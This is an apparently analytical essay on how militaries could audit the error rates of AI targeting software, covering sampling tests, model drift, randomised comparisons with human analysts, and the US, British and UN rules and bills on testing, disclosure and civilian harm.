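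An army could run such a test by mixing the files of verified civilians into a reviewer's ordinary work, made to look like the software's other proposals. This would measure his detection rate, and mixing in verified militants would show how often he rejects correct proposals. The planted civilians should be about as rare as real mistakes, and the reviewer should have his usual number of files and hours. If he catches 90 of 100 planted civilians, his true detection rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The army must also ensure that no planted civilian can end up on a real strike list.

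The West Point experiment randomised the advice that cadets received, which is a good model for this kind of test. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it covered only people who followed wrong advice. People can also fail to act because the software doesn't alert them. An audit could test for this by removing a school or hospital from the software's map and checking whether the reviewer finds it in the satellite image.

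The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have looked for companies to build a testing tool that can include human operators and monitor software continuously, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon claim that new software cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, but they object that saving time doesn't by itself improve accuracy. An audit would have to count the civilian sites that the faster process missed.

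### When an old result stops applying

A test result applies only to the software version, place and period tested. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives the example of road crews who work at night because it is cooler. In a country where crews do this, software that treats roadside digging as a sign of a bomb will make mistakes it wouldn't make elsewhere.

War changes how civilians behave. Suppose software flags anyone who has recently changed both phone and address, and one civilian in 1,000 has done so. In a city of 100,000 civilians, it flags 100. After an evacuation order, one in ten has done both, and the same software flags 10,000. The error rate measured before the order is now 100 times too low.

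The Defense Department guidebook calls this *drift*. Testers can detect it by comparing the software's current input data with the data from its last test, but only if the designers built the system to record its inputs. A sudden change in the data, a new threshold, a move to another region or an updated model would each be a reason to stop using the old error rate until the auditors have drawn a new sample. Model updates may be frequent, since Kane and Chaudhry note that the most advanced AI models change every few months.

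A list of sites also needs to be audited. Each entry could include the date when somebody last confirmed the site's use, and auditors could recheck a random sample of entries of each age. If 10% of the sampled ten-year-old entries turn out to be civilian sites, commanders know how much to trust other entries of that age.

### Can anyone establish the truth in a war?

The most serious objection to such an audit is that auditors often can't establish the ground truth. Investigators can't safely visit many sites, witnesses disappear, and some members of armed groups hide their membership even from their families. A few of these obstacles are permanent, and no sampling method removes them.

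Auditors need the truth only for a sample of people, and they can report the unresolved cases as a range. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reached nearly 150 bombed sites in northern Iraq without an army's resources. Prisoners, captured membership lists and the return of displaced families can also settle cases years later. These sources resolve some types of case better than others. A captured list, for instance, is better evidence that someone was a member than that he wasn't.

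*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a way to guarantee that an AI system's errors stay below a chosen level while checking as few decisions as possible. The guarantee holds only if the auditor recognises every error they examine. A targeting auditor who can't tell a courier from a reporter would not meet that condition.

Where the truth can't be established, the objection counts against claims of precision as much as against audits. An army that can't find out how often it is right has no basis for saying it is right 90% of the time. Shoker and Dorsey would put the burden of proof on the state before it uses a system. A strict version of that rule could keep useful software out of service for lack of data. A trial in which the software scores people but nobody acts on the scores would supply some of the data without putting anyone at risk from its mistakes.

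### Would published error rates help the enemy?

Publishing some of the audit's results would help militants evade the system. If they learned that it misses most people who never change phones, they would stop changing phones. They would also know where to hide if they learned that the miss rate was high in one district. These are good reasons to keep the features, the threshold and the detailed results secret.

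Fighters would learn much less from an overall precision figure for the past year, since it doesn't show which habit gave anyone away. Maven's accuracy figures from the 18th Airborne Corps have been public since 2024, and the military still uses the system. A government could publish totals after a delay and show the details only to auditors with security clearances. Kane and Chaudhry propose that Congress fund testing centres in universities and federal research institutes, and require reports on the results. They name MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations. The public would still have to trust the auditors, but that is easier to justify than trusting the people who chose the targets.

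### Is the fair comparison with human analysts?

An audit would have to measure the error rate of human analysts as well as that of the software, because otherwise nobody knows which is better. Defenders of targeting software rightly object when critics compare it with perfection, since the real alternative is tired and frightened people. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should produce more false positives than analysts do. An army that rejected software with a 5% error rate in favour of analysts with a 10% rate would kill more civilians for the same number of targets.

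Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to make the comparison even when many outcomes are unknown. The method is to decide at random which cases come with the software's advice. In targeting, an army might give its analysts 1,000 files without advice and another 1,000 with it, and have auditors investigate everyone the analysts approve:

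| | Approved | Targets among them | Non-targets among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| With advice | 150 | 100 | 50 |

Nobody knows how many targets the files contain, but random assignment gives both groups about the same number, *T*. Analysts without advice missed *T* − 80 targets, and those with advice missed *T* − 100. Whatever *T* is, the software helped analysts find 20 more targets, but it also led them to wrongly approve 30 more civilians. Real trials would need enough files to rule out chance differences between the groups.

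Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a computer's recommendation in a randomly chosen share of cases. The judge agreed with the computer slightly more often after seeing its advice, but made just as many mistakes. Following the computer's recommendations alone would have led to more mistakes, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. The trial's results can't be used to predict how software would affect a targeting cell, but they show that researchers can run such an experiment while a human makes every decision.

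The method can't give an exact error rate for software acting alone. If auditors investigate only people whom analysts approved, they won't learn whether the software was wrong about the people whom analysts rejected. They would have to investigate some of those people too or report a range for the error rate.

A fair comparison also has to count the people wrongly chosen. Software that makes fewer mistakes per target than analysts do can still put more civilians on the list if, like Lavender, it produces far more targets.

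## What do current rules require to be tested and disclosed?

None of the main rules on targeting explicitly requires a military to measure how often its software picks the wrong people, or to disclose the result. Articles 57 and 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, come closest. Article 57 governs the decision to attack, and Article 36 governs the review of new weapons.

### "Everything feasible"

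Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf thinks this duty is probably also part of customary law, both in civil wars and in wars between states. If so, it binds the United States even though the country has not ratified the treaty.

In Wolf's view, the duty applies at every stage where a civilian could be targeted by mistake. He imagines an air force that carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target, then orders its pilots to bomb from too high to tell it from similar civilian factories.

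"Feasible" usually means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A military may therefore weigh the time and staff a precaution would take, the risk to its own troops and the targets it might miss. It may not weigh these against a flat prohibition, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects. Measuring the error rate, Wolf's first precaution, makes it possible to weigh the others. Wolf adds that if the rate is extremely high and the operators don't correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids.

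This is an interpretation of the article, which doesn't mention error rates. A military could reply that measuring them isn't feasible. That would be reasonable for a platoon under fire, but not for the managers of a long target list, who could check a random sample. Suppose a list has 37,000 names, and investigators need ten hours to establish whether one person is a fighter. Checking 100 randomly chosen names would take 1,000 hours, or one 50-hour week for 20 people. If they found ten errors, the full list would probably include between 2,000 and 6,500 people who didn't belong on it.

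Commanders may also say they had no time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military can't choose a faster way of fighting and then cite the resulting time pressure to excuse skipped precautions. Wolf's test is more lenient, because it counts delay as a military disadvantage. The two positions are compatible if that disadvantage has to be specific. For example, waiting a day may let a mobile rocket launcher escape, but the school in Minab was a fixed building, so waiting would not have risked losing the target.

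Article 57 doesn't require an attacker to publish its checks. Outsiders usually learn about them only if a court or investigator examines the strike.

### Is target-proposing software a weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state chooses its own procedure and does not have to publish the result. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

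Lawyers disagree about whether software that only proposes targets needs such a review. Maps and spreadsheets also help officers choose targets, and nobody reviews those as weapons. But "method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and it could well cover choosing whom to kill by scoring a population. Wolf calls classification by composite proxies a method of warfare, and he cites a 2020 article by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska on reviewing decision support systems under Article 36. The broader reading makes more sense for a system like Lavender than for a program that files reports, because the lawfulness of each attack depends partly on whether the score was right.

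A review might still not produce a useful error rate. Lawyers could reasonably approve a program like SKYNET for finding leads without learning how precise it would be if somebody later used it to choose strikes. Human Rights Watch also warns that militaries are deploying AI faster than anyone can test it. Simulations show only part of how a system fails, and data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

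### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

In the spring of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. US law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapons must pass realistic tests, and many need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not set a maximum false positive rate.

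It also doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a person, so it largely doesn't apply to Maven. The defence analyst Bryan Clark said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that a House proposal to include such software would be a "big change".

Even for autonomous weapons, the directive's force is uncertain. The Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that a Pentagon memo from January had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. In June the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) still cited the requirement as department policy, but complained that federal law contains no clear equivalent.

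### The office that tests weapons

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the service buying a weapon would judge whether it works in combat. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress and publishes an unclassified summary each year. Even after the staff cuts of 2025, the office has the most suitable skills of any existing US office for auditing targeting software. But the law requires the office to assess whether systems are effective and suitable for combat, and a system could meet both standards while still flagging many civilians as targets.

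The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The officials who write the framework could choose to include false positive rates.

### What remains of the civilian harm plan

In 2022, after press investigations of mistaken airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. Just Security describes more than 100 actions over four years, including assigning staff at each major command to assess harm and creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The plan did not require error rates for targeting software, but it created much of what an audit would need, most importantly staff whose job was to find out who had died.

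The Pentagon's inspector general, a watchdog outside the military chain of command, examined the plan in *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026). (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The inspector general found progress until early 2025, when officials proposed major cuts, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The cuts may break federal law because Congress had made parts of the programme mandatory.

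By August 2026, The Intercept (2026) was reporting that the inspector general had called the protection work largely "inactive". The shrunken centre still has some staff, but Wes Bryant, who once led its harm assessments, said they have no "visibility on operations" (The Intercept, 2026), which would prevent them from auditing the strikes.

The military has also stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm, which could have helped corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating such reports (The Intercept, 2026).

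Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders that they were "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. In May 2025, the Pentagon had asked Congress to repeal the law. A defence official said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the administration could not close the centre without a repeal. The Pentagon's request makes it harder to argue that the programme was optional.

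### The yearly count for Congress

The 2018 defence act required the Pentagon to report to Congress by 1 May each year on civilian casualties from the previous year's operations. The report had to list every operation confirmed or reasonably suspected to have harmed civilians, with its date, location and estimated civilian and enemy casualties. Officials could put some details in a classified annex.

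Nobody can calculate an error rate from such a list, because it leaves out strikes that officials believe harmed no civilians. Like other official counts, it also counts misidentified people together with bystanders and relies on the commands' own judgments.

The duty covers military operations but not the CIA's. In 2016 Barack Obama ordered the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly totals for strikes outside war zones, whichever agency carried them out. Donald Trump revoked that order in 2019.

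### The hearing and the bills

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can't write laws, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from universities, think tanks and human rights groups, but none representing the Pentagon, which has the data. In November *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to put to defence officials.

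Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them and finds wide agreement on testing but little on what the tests should show. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which has the most detailed rules, would require tests in realistic conditions with civilians present and tests of how operators and machines work together.

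Only Elissa Slotkin's bill mentions an error rate. It would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgment, but the defense secretary could waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system's error rate is no higher than a trained human operator's. Critics quoted by Responsible Statecraft disagreed about whether this was a strict exception or a loophole, partly because the bill doesn't define "appropriate".

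"Error rate" needs a definition too. Suppose human operators and a machine each classify the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom are targets:

| | Targets missed | Non-targets flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 30 | 10 | 40 (4%) |
| Machine | 5 | 30 | 35 (3.5%) |

If officials counted all errors together, the machine would qualify for the waiver even though it flagged three times as many civilians.

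The Senate's version of the yearly defence bill includes Slotkin's ban without the waiver. Dropping the waiver makes the ban stricter, but apparently also removes the only test that compared error rates. The bill would require realistic testing, reviews that consider the risk to "nontargets", and training for operators in how to question the software.

The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. It would cover systems like Maven and require the Pentagon to make them auditable, but the Pentagon would write the standards itself.

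Both versions would also create a system for recording AI failures, but it would capture only failures that somebody notices. If software flags a civil servant and the army records him as a militant after killing him, nobody will report an incident. According to Just Security, none of the Senate proposals systematically requires the military to assess the harm AI does to civilians or to review strikes afterward when AI played a part.

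The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers normally agree on a joint text for a vote in December or January, and either side's provisions can be dropped before then.

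### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, by consensus, in time for a review conference in November 2026. An agreement would bind only the states that later ratified it. The group focuses on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, so its work largely leaves out decision support systems.

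A separate set of talks does include them. Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, governments and outside groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI. In its briefing for that meeting, Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states adopt safeguards, and for common practices on testing, auditing and reporting. The meeting had no power to impose any of these measures. Earlier political declarations on military AI consisted mostly of what Human Rights Watch calls "high-level and abstract language".

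### Britain's testing policy

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it, but the Ministry of Defence doesn't publish its weapons reviews. The ministry's 2024 AI policy, JSP 936, is broader than the US directive because it applies to AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. Project teams must assess a system's risks and test it, and senior officials are accountable for the results. The policy doesn't require the ministry to publish a false positive rate.

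Britain would also struggle to check such a rate against what happens in war. For years the ministry acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In 2026 the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights recommended that Britain develop systems to track civilian harm, formalise its investigations and clarify who is in charge of the policy.

### Who sees the results

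Existing rules differ in what they require instead of an error rate, and governments keep most of their results internal.

| Rule or office | What it asks for | Who sees the results | Who can check from outside the chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Everything feasible to verify a target | The attacker | Courts and investigators, after a strike |
| Article 36 | Whether a weapon or method would be lawful | The government that reviews it | Nobody by right |
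| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests of autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials | The inspector general |
| US operational test office | Effectiveness and suitability in combat | The secretary and Congress, with a public summary | The office itself, though it belongs to the Pentagon |
| 2022 civilian harm plan | Assessments of civilian harm | Commands and Pentagon officials | The inspector general and Congress's auditors |
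| Yearly casualty report | Casualties in operations known or suspected to have harmed civilians | Congress, and the public except for the annex | Congress, if it obtains the underlying evidence |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Risk assessments and tests of defence AI | Defence officials and ministers | No outside body with a set role |

### Who could audit a secret system?

Militaries have reasons for secrecy beyond the risk that fighters will learn to evade detection. A target file may identify an informant or reveal which phones an agency can intercept. Allies share intelligence on condition that nobody passes it on, and companies want to protect their software. But secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell why a particular file is withheld. Just Security recounts that after the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Pentagon withheld the investigation report as classified.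 The New York Times later obtained part of it through a lawsuit, so at least some of it was safe to release.

These reasons justify keeping the files from the public, but not from auditors with security clearances. Such auditors can publish useful figures without exposing sources, as they did for the FBI's secret surveillance applications. In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on a sample of 29 applications. The FBI could not produce the required file of supporting evidence for four of them. The auditors found apparent errors in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application. They had picked the sample by judgement, so the figures do not give an error rate for all applications, but a random sample would have been no harder to keep secret.

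The Pentagon's inspector general could do similar work on targeting. In May 2026 the office announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which carries out the boat strikes, selects and attacks targets (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026). But the defense secretary can stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, though the secretary must tell Congress. The president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

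The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected, because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. It has already examined how the 2022 plan drew on earlier studies of civilian harm. To judge individual strikes, it would need intelligence analysts and a legal right to the files.

Neither office could reconstruct a targeting decision without records of it. Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep such records, but Just Security notes that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what they must contain. An audit would require the score, the threshold, the software version and the evidence the reviewer saw. The records would also have to cover people who were rejected as targets or never flagged.
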